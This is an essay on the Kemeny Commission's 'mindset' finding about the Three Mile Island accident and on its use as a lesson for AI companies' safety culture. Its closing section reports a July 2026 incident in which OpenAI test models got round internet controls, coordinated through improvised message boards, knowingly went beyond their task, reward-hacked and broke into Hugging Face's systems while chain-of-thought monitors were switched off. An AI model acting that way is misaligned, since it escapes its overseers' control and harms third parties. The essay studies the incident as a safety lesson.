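# The Kemeny Commission's "mindset" finding on Three Mile Island and its use as a lesson for AI safety culture

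## The accident and the commission that investigated it

Three Mile Island is a nuclear power station on an island in the Susquehanna River, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979 the core of its second reactor partly melted, in what remains the worst accident at a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. President Jimmy Carter appointed a 12-member commission to find out why. Most writers call the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) the Kemeny Commission, after its chairman, the mathematician John Kemeny. It concluded that the fundamental problems lay with people and organisations, and that the industry and its regulator shared a "mindset" that had kept both from seeing the danger. Writers on artificial intelligence have since used that conclusion to warn the companies that build the most capable AI models. How far the warning applies to AI depends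 a good deal on what went wrong at the plant.

### The plant and who answered for it

The utility Metropolitan Edison, a subsidiary of General Public Utilities, ran the plant and employed its control room operators. Babcock & Wilcox supplied the reactor and its steam-raising equipment. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed and inspected the plant and monitored operator training. Operators learned some of the work on the job, and the equipment makers taught them the rest under contract.

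The reactor had two separate water circuits. In the primary circuit, pumps pushed water through the hot core at a pressure high enough to keep it from boiling. That water then passed through steam generators, where it heated the water in the secondary circuit until it boiled. The steam drove the turbine that made electricity, and pumps sent the condensed water (the "feedwater") back to the steam generators. The secondary circuit therefore carried heat away from the core as well as producing power.

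A tank called the pressuriser, attached to the primary circuit, held water with a cushion of steam on top that absorbed changes in pressure. A relief valve could let steam out if the pressure climbed too high. The control room had no instrument that directly showed how much water was in the primary circuit, so operators judged this from the water level in the pressuriser.

### The morning of 28 March

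The accident began with routine work in the secondary circuit. About eleven hours earlier, operators trying to clear a blockage in one of the filters that clean the feedwater had forced a little water into an air line that served the plant's instruments. At about 4:00 a.m., this water caused the feedwater pumps to stop, and the turbine shut down. Emergency feedwater pumps started automatically, but no water got through because a valve was closed in each of their two lines, possibly left that way after a test two days earlier. An operator saw that the pumps were running but missed the closed valves. A maintenance tag hung over the position lights of one of them.

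With nothing to carry its heat away, the primary water heated up and expanded, which raised the pressure. The relief valve opened, as it should have. Eight seconds after the turbine stopped, the reactor shut down automatically when control rods fell into the core and ended the chain reaction. The fuel still gave off heat after shutdown because its radioactive products kept decaying. This decay heat was at first about 6 per cent of the reactor's earlier power, so the core still needed a steady supply of water. Within seconds the pressure had dropped enough that the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open.

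When a light on the control panel went out, the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. But the light showed only whether electric power was reaching the solenoid that worked the valve, and the valve was still open. It had stuck open once before, during start-up tests, and the light was added afterward as a remedy, but it helped to hide this second failure. A sensor on the pipe beyond the valve gave a high temperature reading because hot coolant was pouring past it. However, the gauge was behind an instrument panel seven feet high, and nobody had trained the operators to use it to check the valve.

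As coolant escaped, the emergency core cooling system came on automatically and began pumping water into the primary circuit. This was the right response, but the operators cut it back, a decision that made sense given their training. In the loss-of-coolant accidents that their training and procedures covered, the pressure and the pressuriser level fell together. That morning the pressure fell while the level rose, because steam leaving through the open valve lowered the pressure at the top of the pressuriser and water from the rest of the circuit surged up into it. The pressuriser therefore looked full while the core was losing water. The operators had also learned a firm rule never to let the pressuriser "go solid", meaning fill completely with water, because it would then lose its steam cushion. They saw the level rising, feared that they were overfilling the system, and followed the rule.

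The accident then unfolded more slowly, and for more than two hours nobody in the control room understood it. At 4:11 an alarm signalled water collecting in the sump of the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor. At about 5:20 the main coolant pumps began to run roughly because steam was mixed with the water passing through them. The operators switched them off, expecting the water to keep circulating by itself, but steam blocked the flow. Soon after 6:00 the top of the core was out of the water. The metal tubes that held the fuel reacted with the steam, producing hydrogen and more heat. Around the same time, someone arriving for the next shift noticed the high temperatures beyond the relief valve and closed a backup valve behind it. By then about 32,000 US gallons (120,000 litres) of coolant had drained away. Radiation alarms sounded at 6:45. It took about 16 hours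 from the start of the accident to restart the main pumps and bring the core temperature down.

By 8:00 that morning roughly half of the uranium fuel had melted. Nobody knew this until workers opened the reactor vessel years later. The Kemeny Commission found that for four days the plant's managers, state and federal officials and the public were unclear about how serious the accident was. Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor told reporters that nobody had detected any increase in normal radiation levels, and another official contradicted him. The NRC had no clear chain of command for an emergency, and no authority to give the utility orders or evacuate the area. One of its commissioners later wrote that it took five weeks to learn that operators had measured fuel temperatures near the melting point.

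The containment building held most of the radioactive material. Some radioactive gas and a little radioactive iodine escaped, partly because pumps had moved contaminated water from the containment sump to an auxiliary building. The doses were small and had no detectable effect on the health of workers or the public. Some later studies found raised cancer rates near the plant and others did not, and it is hard to establish whether the accident caused any increase. The clean-up lasted until 1993 and cost about $1 billion. For people living nearby, the accident was closer to a near miss than a disaster, so the case for treating it as a grave warning rests on how it happened and what might have followed.

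### The commission

On 11 April 1979, two weeks after the accident, Carter signed the order that created the commission. It called for a technical assessment of the events and their causes. The commissioners were also to examine the utility's role, the emergency response of the NRC and other authorities, the NRC's licensing, inspection and enforcement at the plant, and the information the public had received, and then to make recommendations. They had six months from their first meeting. The broad charge mattered for the result because an inquiry into equipment alone could have stopped at the valve and the light, without examining the company or the regulator.

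The order barred full-time officials of the executive branch from membership, and none of the 12 members came from a utility, a reactor manufacturer or the NRC. They included Bruce Babbitt, the governor of Arizona; Lloyd McBride, president of the steelworkers' union; Russell Peterson, head of the National Audubon Society; Patrick Haggerty, a former chairman of Texas Instruments; Harry McPherson, a Washington lawyer who had been counsel to President Johnson; Cora Marrett, a sociologist; Carolyn Lewis, a journalist; Paul Marks, a professor of medicine; and Anne Trunk, a mother of six who lived in Middletown, the town next to the plant. The group can fairly be described as outsiders, though two members had nuclear backgrounds. Thomas Pigford was a professor of nuclear engineering who had directed reactor projects at the company General Atomic in the 1950s and later sat on the federal panel that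 hears licensing cases. Theodore Taylor, a physicist, had worked at Los Alamos and General Atomic and had advised the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission.

Kemeny was president of Dartmouth College. Born in Budapest in 1926, he came to the United States at 14, worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos while still a student, and was a research assistant to Albert Einstein. At Dartmouth he built up the mathematics department and, with Thomas Kurtz, invented the programming language BASIC. He was not an expert on nuclear power and was surprised that Carter chose him. In a 1980 article, he wrote that he had had no particular opinion on nuclear power before chairing the commission. MIT Technology Review's *Notes on a Meltdown* (2009) quotes the article at length.

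In May 1979 Congress gave the commission power to issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath. Its staff grew to more than 60 and included engineers, physicians, sociologists, journalists and lawyers, many on loan from agencies such as NASA and the Department of Justice. A separate task force handled each main part of the commission's assignment. Over the six months the commission held 12 days of public hearings, and the staff took more than 150 depositions and reviewed hundreds of thousands of pages of documents. The staff also obtained computer analyses of the accident from national laboratories, studied the coverage in 43 newspapers and examined how the accident affected people's behaviour. They wrote up their findings in more than 30 reports.

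By Kemeny's account, the hearings changed the direction of the inquiry. At the first meeting, four weeks after the accident, everyone was telling the commissioners that it was a simple case of operator error. Then the operators testified that nobody had ever trained them for anything like what they had faced. "I didn't believe them at the time," Kemeny wrote, but he came to see that they were telling the truth. When the commissioners looked into the training, the head of the programme at one manufacturer proudly described his most important improvement. He explained that engineers could not talk so that people understood them, and so "no engineer is allowed to participate in the training of operators." The operators had learned rules, such as the one about the pressuriser, from people who could not have told them much about why the rules held or when they would fail.

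The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island accepted that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators or their supervisors had kept the emergency cooling on. In its preface, it called the inappropriate actions of those running the plant the major cause. But it denied that "operator error", the verdict of other investigations, explained the fundamental causes. It listed several things that had confused the operators, including poor training, procedures that could be read as telling them to do what they did, and lessons from earlier incidents that had never reached them.

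The commission delivered its report, *The Need for Change: The Legacy of TMI*, to Carter on 30 October 1979. A majority had approved each recommendation, and several members added views of their own. The report called for fundamental changes in organisation, procedures and practices and, "above all", in attitudes, at the NRC and in the nuclear industry. People who quote this conclusion tend to leave out its reservation that it applied to the industry only so far as the institutions under investigation were typical. In studying one accident at one plant, the commission had looked closely at a single utility, its principal suppliers and the NRC, and it said that it had not examined the whole industry. Its view of the NRC is therefore better supported than its view of the rest of the industry, which it knew mainly through the NRC's files and witnesses. The commission also declined to decide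 how safe is safe enough, or whether the country should go on building reactors.

Congress, the industry and the NRC also ran their own investigations. The NRC's was the most important. The agency funded a special inquiry group led by an outside lawyer, Mitchell Rogovin. The Rogovin inquiry reported in January 1980, and later accounts of what the operators saw and did in the control room draw heavily on its report.

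### Safety culture, before the term existed

People who cite the Kemeny Commission today usually do so when discussing "safety culture", a term the commissioners did not have. Ronald Knief (2013), an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories who worked on training and risk management at Three Mile Island through the 1980s, traces it to a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident by an international advisory group on nuclear safety. In 1991 the same group defined safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues at a nuclear plant get the attention they deserve, as an overriding priority. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American utilities had set up after Three Mile Island, offered its own version in 2012, describing a shared commitment "to emphasize safety over competing goals". The later wording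 is more useful for judging a company because it focuses on moments when safety conflicts with other goals.

Knief concedes that the nuclear profession does not trace the idea of safety culture to Three Mile Island, but he lists the commission's remarks about people and the "system" around them as a forerunner. He also makes the much stronger claim that acting on the lessons of 1979 could have prevented Chernobyl. Nobody can test that, and Knief has some stake in the value of those lessons because he spent a decade putting them into practice. But he draws a specific parallel. Chernobyl's designers knew of particular weaknesses in the reactor and did not tell its operators. At Three Mile Island, an engineer at the vendor had warned of the mistake the operators would make 13 months before the accident, but no new instructions had reached the control room. Soviet officials did not see the similarity.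 Anatoly Aleksandrov, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had declared in *Pravda* that the American accident could only have happened in a capitalist country, where profit comes before safety.

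## What the commission meant by "mindset"

In its overview, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island described what had gone wrong as "people-related problems". The phrase covered the shortcomings of individuals and also the whole "system" that builds, runs and regulates nuclear plants. The commission had found badly structured organisations, faulty procedures, and key people and groups who did not communicate. A memo that nobody at Babcock & Wilcox acted on and a gap in the NRC's licensing rules were both people-related problems in this sense.

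The phrase covers more than operator error, though a headline like that of Physics Today's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident* (1980) makes it easy to misread as a polite way of saying just that. The article itself explained that the operators were not entirely to blame. The sociologist Charles Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, complained that the commission blamed everyone, "but most particularly the operators". He had some grounds, since the commission called their actions the major cause. But it traced those actions to failings for which it held the utility, its suppliers and the NRC responsible. It also found that the plant's training met the NRC's standard and that its candidates scored above the national average in the NRC's examinations, so putting other licensed operators in the control room would probably not have helped.

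### Where the word came from

The commissioners took the word "mindset" from testimony. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, it came up repeatedly, and Roger Mattson, who directed the NRC's Division of Systems Safety, used it five times within ten minutes at one hearing. Perrow writes that the commissioners often used it when questioning witnesses, so some witnesses may have picked it up from them.

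Mattson's best-known remark was that the mindset had been "that the operator was a force for good", so that leaving the operator out of an analysis was "a measure of conservatism", or caution. Analysts who calculated how a reactor would cope without human help thought their results were pessimistic, because they assumed an operator could only improve the outcome. They had left out the possibility that operators would make things worse, as they did at Three Mile Island when they cut back the automatic cooling, which had come on correctly.

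The commission called this preoccupation with equipment the most serious "mindset", and its overview used the word only for that. It described the rest as attitudes and practices and never numbered them. Its text divides fairly naturally into five assumptions, though the evidence is better for some than for others.

### The five assumptions

The broadest part of the mindset was the belief that the plants were already safe enough. After years with no evidence that a reactor had hurt any member of the public, this belief "grew into a conviction". It showed most clearly in emergency planning, which the NRC gave low priority, partly because it was confident in reactor safeguards and partly to avoid worrying the public. The NRC required a plan only for the area within two miles of Three Mile Island, but during the accident officials considered evacuating people up to 20 miles away. The commission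 wanted everyone involved to regard nuclear power as "by its very nature potentially dangerous" and to keep asking whether the existing safeguards were sufficient.

People with this mindset also thought of safety as a matter of equipment. Three days after the report came out, Kemeny called the NRC "an agency hypnotized by equipment" in a speech at Dartmouth (*An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*, 1979). He thought its operator training section had eight or nine full-time employees. The NRC set no minimum education for operators, and a candidate could fail the emergency procedures part of the examination and still pass on the average mark. No office at the agency studied how people and machines worked together. Inspectors who investigated an incident focused more on which equipment had failed than on what the operators had done.

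The third assumption was that if a plant could survive the worst equipment failures, there was no need to worry about "less important" accidents. Regulators and designers came to this view after thoroughly analysing such failures, including the break of a huge pipe carrying cooling water. A large break requires a response so fast that only automatic equipment can provide it. But a small leak may develop slowly, and the outcome can then depend on what operators do, so neglecting small leaks also meant neglecting the operators' role.

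The commission added that applicants for a licence had to analyse only "single-failure" accidents, not two independent failures at once. Thomas Pigford, the nuclear engineer among the commissioners, thought this misleading. He explained in a separate statement that the rule, despite its name, assumed at least three failures: an initial breakdown, the loss of either the internal or the external power supply, and the failure of whichever other active component would make matters worst. In his view, the analyses fell short because they ignored poorly trained operators with inadequate procedures, who could defeat the safety system. His statement corrects the commission's account of the rule but supports its larger complaint about operators.

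People in the industry also treated meeting the regulations as the same thing as being safe. The rules had grown so long and complex that companies and the NRC spent immense effort on compliance. In its findings on the NRC, the commission gave the example of parts labelled "safety-related", which had to meet the agency's design criteria and were ordinarily the only parts inspectors looked at. Neither the relief valve nor the backup valve behind it had the label, in each case because the other valve was there. Metropolitan Edison's quality assurance programme met the NRC's requirements without covering either the relief valve or the feedwater filters where the trouble started.

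Shortly before the accident, the principal NRC inspector for the reactor completed an inspection by reading the utility's records and interviewing staff, without examining any equipment. This is surprising if the agency was fixated on equipment, and it suggests that by 1979 the agency paid at least as much attention to paperwork.

Finally, the NRC put licensing first. Congress had created it in 1974 to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion, but one of the NRC's commissioners still thought it "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". When a safety problem affected several plants, the staff could label it "generic" and license each plant without solving it. In 1976, for example, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safeguards reviewed the application for the second reactor at Three Mile Island and asked for further study of various possible accidents,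 including improbable ones. The staff called this a generic issue, and in 1978 the NRC licensed the reactor with the issue still open. The full safety review also came only at the operating-licence stage, after the owners had spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars, and the commission thought this could make officials reluctant to order major changes.

At the plant itself, the commission found a remarkable tolerance for problems. A shift supervisor testified that the control room never had fewer than 52 alarms showing. Burns and Roe, the engineering firm that designed the plant, had recognised that too many alarms would be dangerous but never resolved the problem. More than 100 went off early in the accident. Procedures required operators to close the backup valve if the temperature in the pipe beyond the relief valve exceeded 130°F (54°C). The temperature had been above that for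 weeks, but they had left the valve open. After an incident in April 1978, a control room operator complained to superiors about the room's design, but the utility changed nothing. Analysts with no nuclear background screened reports from other plants, and the training department gave one two-hour class a year on events at those plants.

### Davis-Besse, 1977

One of those other plants was Davis-Besse in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. On 24 September 1977 its relief valve stuck open. The pressure fell, the water level in the pressuriser rose, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling, as the operators at Three Mile Island would 18 months later. The Davis-Besse operators were luckier because their reactor was running at 9 per cent of full power, its new fuel gave off little decay heat, and they found the open valve in about 20 minutes.

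Kemeny said his commission learned more from this incident than from anything else it found. A Babcock & Wilcox investigator asked the operators why they had turned the water off, and they said they had been watching the pressuriser. He took the matter to a senior engineer, Bert Dunn, who saw that the pressuriser could look full while the core was nearly empty. Dunn wrote a memo urging the company to warn operators. He wrote that it was quite possible, "perhaps probable", that the same actions at full power would have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel.

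The training division objected that too much water could fill the pressuriser and damage equipment. Dunn answered that nobody should worry about that when the alternative was an uncovered core. Still unsure, the trainers sent the memo to another division, which had just received new NRC regulations and orders to drop everything else for three months. The heads of the two groups later met at a coffee machine (a water cooler in Perrow's version). One asked about the memo, and the other's answer could have meant either that Dunn was right or that there was nothing to worry about. The company sent out the new instructions two weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island.

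Two other people had seen the danger. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, spent about five months trying to interest his superiors in what the operators had done at Davis-Besse. On 21 March 1979, a week before the accident, he went over their heads and met with two of the agency's commissioners, who took him seriously. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority named Michelson had identified the same problem in a written analysis. Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to reply to it and never passed his concern on to the utilities that ran its reactors.

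Most of the five assumptions show up plainly in this history. Nobody was hurt, so the incident did not disturb the general confidence. The NRC published a description of it under the heading "valve malfunction" and did not mention that the operators had interrupted the cooling. The misleading rise in the pressuriser's water level was a feature of a small leak, a kind of accident that licensing reviews had largely passed over. The division that might have settled the question put it aside to comply with new regulations. The fifth assumption fits more loosely. The danger was common to a whole make of reactor, so it was not a problem for any one plant's licence, and the NRC had no systematic way to look for such dangers in the reports it collected. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had criticised the NRC for this in 1978.

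### People and equipment

The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, in *Assesment of J. Kemeny's Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI*, objected to the commission's division between people and equipment. He argued that human factors engineering, the study of how machines suit their users, makes no "crisp distinction" between the two. He also argued that some technologies put an unrealistic burden on the people who run them, and that important engineering problems, such as the design of pipes and of emergency cooling, were still unsolved. Nader thought findings this serious called for a moratorium on new plants, and he blamed Kemeny for failing to negotiate one. By Kemeny's account, eight of the 12 members voted for at least one of three versions of a moratorium, but no version got the seven votes it needed. Pigford also disliked the division between people and equipment, but because he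 thought the emphasis on people obscured how well the safety equipment had worked.

The commission would presumably reply to Nader that it had counted the control room among the people-related problems. But a control panel is equipment, and calling its design a people problem stretches the term a long way.

Evidence from one of the commission's own hearings supports Nader. On 22 August 1979, Joseph LaFleur of the NRC answered questions about an August 1974 incident at Beznau, a Westinghouse plant in Switzerland (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, *Public Hearing*, 1979). A relief valve had stuck open there too, and the pressuriser level had risen while the pressure fell. An operator noticed early and blocked the valve off. The emergency cooling had not started automatically because the controls required both low pressure and a low pressuriser level. Westinghouse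 had designed its controls around much the same belief that Babcock & Wilcox's trainers had taught operators. American plants had these controls too, and LaFleur agreed that they were vulnerable.

The distinction between people and equipment is therefore weak. The idea of a mindset is better supported, because two rival manufacturers had relied on the same mistaken assumption, and one had built it into its hardware.

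### Explanation or hindsight

Perrow's challenge is more fundamental. He was neither a member of the commission nor its in-house theorist, though he is sometimes taken for one or the other. According to IEEE Spectrum's *A career that's no accident*, he had never thought about industrial accidents when he agreed to help a government investigation of this one. The *Charles Perrow CV* lists the resulting 1979 background paper for the commission, "TMI--A Normal Accident". He published the argument in 1981 and later expanded it into a book.

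Perrow calls an accident "normal" when it comes from the character of the system and is therefore bound to happen sooner or later, however rarely. The parts of such a system interact in ways too complex for anyone to foresee, and they are "tightly coupled", so a disturbance in one spreads quickly to the others. Small failures then combine into something that the people in charge cannot understand while it is happening, so they act on a familiar explanation. Better training and equipment help with simpler accidents, but extra safety devices also add to the complexity.

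Perrow and the commission both called the accident inevitable, but meant different things. The commission thought an accident like this was "eventually inevitable" given the deficiencies it had found, which leaves open the possibility that correcting them would make a difference. Perrow thought such accidents would happen "even in the best of plants", and he did not consider Metropolitan Edison especially negligent. He pointed out that ammonia plants, though part of a mature industry, still averaged 10 or 11 shutdowns a year and a fire every 11 months.

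On this view, the search for a mindset is mostly hindsight. Utilities sent the NRC about 2,000 reports of significant events every year, and no one could tell which mattered until afterwards. The manager at Babcock & Wilcox who let Dunn's memo drop insisted that communication had not failed and that the matter had just been a low priority. Perrow agreed. A mindset is also useful, because it lets an organisation work "without an agony of choice over every contingency". If every organisation needs a mindset, investigators will always find one to blame after an accident.

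Two of the commissioners gave this worry some support. Pigford wrote that the commission had not directly examined people's attitudes from before the accident and could not have, because it could only look at what they had done. He thought it would do better to treat attitudes as symptoms of the forces acting on people. Russell Peterson, the environmentalist, complained of a minority that had resisted anything likely to delay new plants, then charged that the commission and its staff were not free of the mindset that nuclear energy was adequately safe. Peterson may have been right, but people who explain a failure by a mindset can easily start to attribute one to anyone who disagrees with them.

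The commission's best reply is that some of its evidence was written before the accident. In 1974 WASH-1400, a large government-funded study of reactor safety, had calculated that small leaks were much more likely than the large breaks on which plant designs were based, and could have the same consequences. By the time of the accident, American plants had accumulated more than 400 reactor-years of operation. From the study's figures, the commission concluded that an accident like this one "should have been expected" in that time. The NRC had made no systematic use of the study. Perrow's claim that a normal accident is unimaginable is hard to reconcile with his own description of Michelson's analysis as "remarkably prescient". And the NRC had filed Davis-Besse under "valve malfunction" when nobody could have known how much the operators' part in it would matter.

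That is enough, I think most readers would grant, to show that the commission did more than relabel the accident.

It is less certain that a better mindset would have prevented the accident. LaFleur guessed that the NRC would not have changed the Westinghouse controls even if it had heard about Beznau in time, because one incident that ends well seldom leads to new rules. According to Perrow, Dunn's remedy of telling operators to keep the emergency cooling on proved dangerous at another plant some months later, and the experts moved the instructions back towards the old ones.

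Perrow's forecast, in its strongest form, has not held up. He expected about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents in the United States within five years. The number of near accidents depends on what one counts, but no American commercial plant has since had an accident as bad as Three Mile Island. Some people also accept his description of complex systems without sharing his pessimism. *High reliability organizations* (2019) contrasts him with the systems engineer Nancy Leveson, who deals with the same features but has more confidence that people can manage them.

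Pigford's point about underlying forces is harder to answer, at least for the last two assumptions. The commission itself found that utilities and manufacturers often had a strong financial reason not to report problems that might bring stricter regulation. A company that does the minimum under such rules may simply be following its interests. But self-interest does not explain what happened to Dunn's memo. As Kemeny pointed out, Dunn was not criticising the company's equipment, and Babcock & Wilcox had "every selfish interest" in getting the warning out.

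## How the finding is applied to AI companies

Writers on AI often invoke nuclear power and sometimes mention Three Mile Island, but they hardly ever cite the Kemeny Commission. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. Much of the review deals with the atomic bomb, international agencies and rivalry between states. A newer group of works covers domestic safety regulation and urges AI developers to build a strong safety culture, but the review mentions neither the accident nor the commission.

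### Who cites the commission

The clearest exception is *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how organisations drift into disaster. It cites the commission once, for its conclusion that the accident resulted from the way the NRC and the industry had approached reactor safety. It never uses the word "mindset", and it relies on Perrow and the historian J. Samuel Walker for events in the control room. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) also lists the commission's report in its references, but it is about the use of AI in the nuclear industry.

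Other writers cite the accident but not the commission's report, or draw on nuclear safety in general. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, cites the Rogovin report, Perrow and the sociologist Diane Vaughan. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), by Kroll, Smart and colleagues, includes Three Mile Island in a list of disasters and in a table, as a case of fragmented knowledge about the state of maintenance. David Manheim's *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023) draws on nuclear safety more broadly. So does *Affirmative safety* (2024), which suggests that AI developers might have to show evidence of their safety culture. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had resigned and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should run like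 nuclear plants.

Neither of the two 2026 papers on disasters quotes the "mindset" passage, which seems to have had little direct influence on the debate about AI. The idea reaches AI companies mostly through Vaughan and Perrow, even though Perrow thought the search for a mindset was mostly hindsight.

### Two arguments from past disasters

Barkett and colleagues build on Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance. An organisation departs from a safety standard, nothing goes wrong, and people gradually come to regard the departure as normal. This can happen without anyone being reckless or dishonest. Vaughan developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had found erosion in the seals of the booster rockets after earlier flights, but each safe return made the next approval easier. By the night before the launch, those who wanted to wait had to prove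 that flying was unsafe, although NASA should have had to prove that it was safe.

The paper describes four mechanisms behind such failures. Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. People take a period without accidents as evidence of safety. Division of labour and layers of management keep information from those who could act on it, a problem Vaughan calls structural secrecy. Regulators grow too close to the companies they oversee.

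Barkett and colleagues trace these mechanisms through *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, then look for them at AI companies. The pressure comes from competition between companies and between the United States and China, while good benchmark scores and uneventful releases provide the false assurance. Safety researchers work apart from product teams, and several have resigned in public, complaining that products came first. The companies also write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies, much as Boeing employees did certification work for the federal aviation regulator. Barkett and colleagues conclude that a company could complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster.

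Three Mile Island fits this scheme less well than *Challenger* does. Barkett and colleagues describe a plant where improvised workarounds had become standard practice, and some of the commission's evidence supports this description, such as the backup valve left open for weeks and the dozens of standing alarms. But the operators were following their training when they cut back the emergency cooling. The NRC didn't break a standard by neglecting small leaks either, because the standard concentrated on the wrong accidents.

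The paper also claims that in all three disasters people raised concerns through the proper channels and their organisations overruled them. In the case of Three Mile Island, however, nobody overruled Bert Dunn, the Babcock & Wilcox engineer who warned about the pressuriser; his memo stalled between two divisions.

Normalization of deviance therefore differs from the commission's diagnosis. It applies when people drift from a sound rule, whereas the people the commission studied had mostly followed rules that rested on a false assumption. AI companies have few settled rules to drift from. Barkett and colleagues observe that practices that would look deviant under a mature standard may become the standard, which is closer to a mindset than to the gradual drift Vaughan described.

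Kroll and colleagues start from systems safety, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and organisations. A system can fail even when every component meets its specification. They draw six "unlearned lessons" from past disasters: organisations underestimate risk, reward growth over safety, work in a permanent rush, suppress bad news, mistake safe components for a safe system, and push responsibility down to operators and users.

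They give an AI counterpart for each, such as treating a good benchmark score as proof of safety, or giving safety reviewers no power to stop a release. In one of their cases, a hospital model selected patients for extra care using past spending as a measure of illness. The developers had worried about bias, but the model still underestimated the needs of Black patients, because Black patients in the United States spend less on care for the same conditions.

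Kroll and colleagues are wary of safety culture as a remedy. Managers cannot simply install a culture, and an official critic who lacks independence or influence may provide only the appearance of scrutiny. They think it matters more whether the company has agreed beforehand to treat certain concerns as decisive. Their best example is the "error budget" used by engineers who keep large online services running. Managers accept this limit on failures in advance, and it can delay new features when a service exceeds it. Executives can usually override the limit, but they then face a formal review.

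People worried about superintelligent machines can draw only partial support from Kroll and colleagues, who reject speculation about existential risk and want AI safety to concentrate on the harm that existing systems do.

### What went wrong at OpenAI in July 2026

A recent incident allows a closer comparison with the accident than either paper attempts. In July 2026, during tests of their hacking ability, several OpenAI models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of the company's own research systems and into those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and two independent research firms published their findings on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), separates the models' behaviour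 from gaps in safeguards and in the company's response.

The models were clearly part of the problem. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. The models looked for answers elsewhere instead of giving up. Agents (copies of a model working autonomously) were supposed to work separately, but they left messages for one another, shared discoveries and adopted one another's goals. Some noted in their written reasoning that they were probably going beyond the task and then continued, while others refused to take part.

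OpenAI attributes much of this to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its trainers did not intend. The company later found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced it. So even the fault in the model came from human choices about training.

OpenAI made matters worse by running the tests without all the protections it gives its public products, because it wanted to learn what the models were capable of. It later found that the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. It had also left off the automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning, though these already covered many training runs and most internal coding work. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted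 the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The monitors it had in July may have performed less well, because the investigators improved theirs with hindsight.

People had also missed warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down a shared software service. The security team blocked a route it knew about and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. But the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or what it implied. The agents soon built another board, and within days they were inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models only on 20 July, after a security alert the day before.

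This strongly resembles the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse, though neither OpenAI nor Barkett and colleagues make the comparison. In both cases, someone had already seen the dangerous behaviour, and those who responded treated it as an equipment fault. The NRC had filed Davis-Besse under "valve malfunction", and OpenAI's security team repaired a software service. OpenAI had only about six weeks to make the connection, compared with the nuclear industry's 18 months, but all the information it needed was inside one company.

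Two employees had raised a related concern months earlier. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* story, describes emails in which they told top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no further safeguards.

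OpenAI later found much the same gap. Perrow's point about hindsight applies, though, since the emails became news only after the break-in and nobody outside knows how many other warnings the executives had received. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the same story, includes a response from OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who said that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns.

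### The five assumptions at an AI company

None of these writers goes through the commission's five assumptions one by one, so most of the matches that follow are inferences.

The belief that the plants were already safe enough has no exact equivalent at AI companies. Barkett and colleagues see something like it when a company treats each uneventful release as proof that the next will be safe. Robinson describes a different attitude at OpenAI. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he writes that the company has thrived by trial and error, which "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". A company that works this way only has to believe that its failures will be small enough to learn from, not that its products are safe. That belief also rests on a good record, and Robinson thinks the failures are growing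 as the systems become more capable. OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures.

The commission's central complaint was that people thought of safety as a matter of equipment. Kroll and colleagues say much the same about benchmarks, filters and alignment training. Most of the measures OpenAI announced after the July incident are technical, including stronger isolation, wider monitoring and new kinds of training. But the company is also writing clearer rules about who must respond to an alert, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Kemeny's description of an agency "hypnotized by equipment" would be unfair to a company that does this, provided that staff stop runs even when a deadline is close.

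Regulators in the 1970s studied the largest pipe breaks and neglected small leaks. An AI company might similarly concentrate on the public release of a dangerous model and pay less attention to the routine work that comes before it. OpenAI kept its strongest protections for the products its customers use, but one incident there mainly involved a research model that it had never meant to release. The incident began on 12 May with something easy to dismiss, a note from an agent asking others for a missing file. One incident is not enough to show that AI companies in general overlook small failures.

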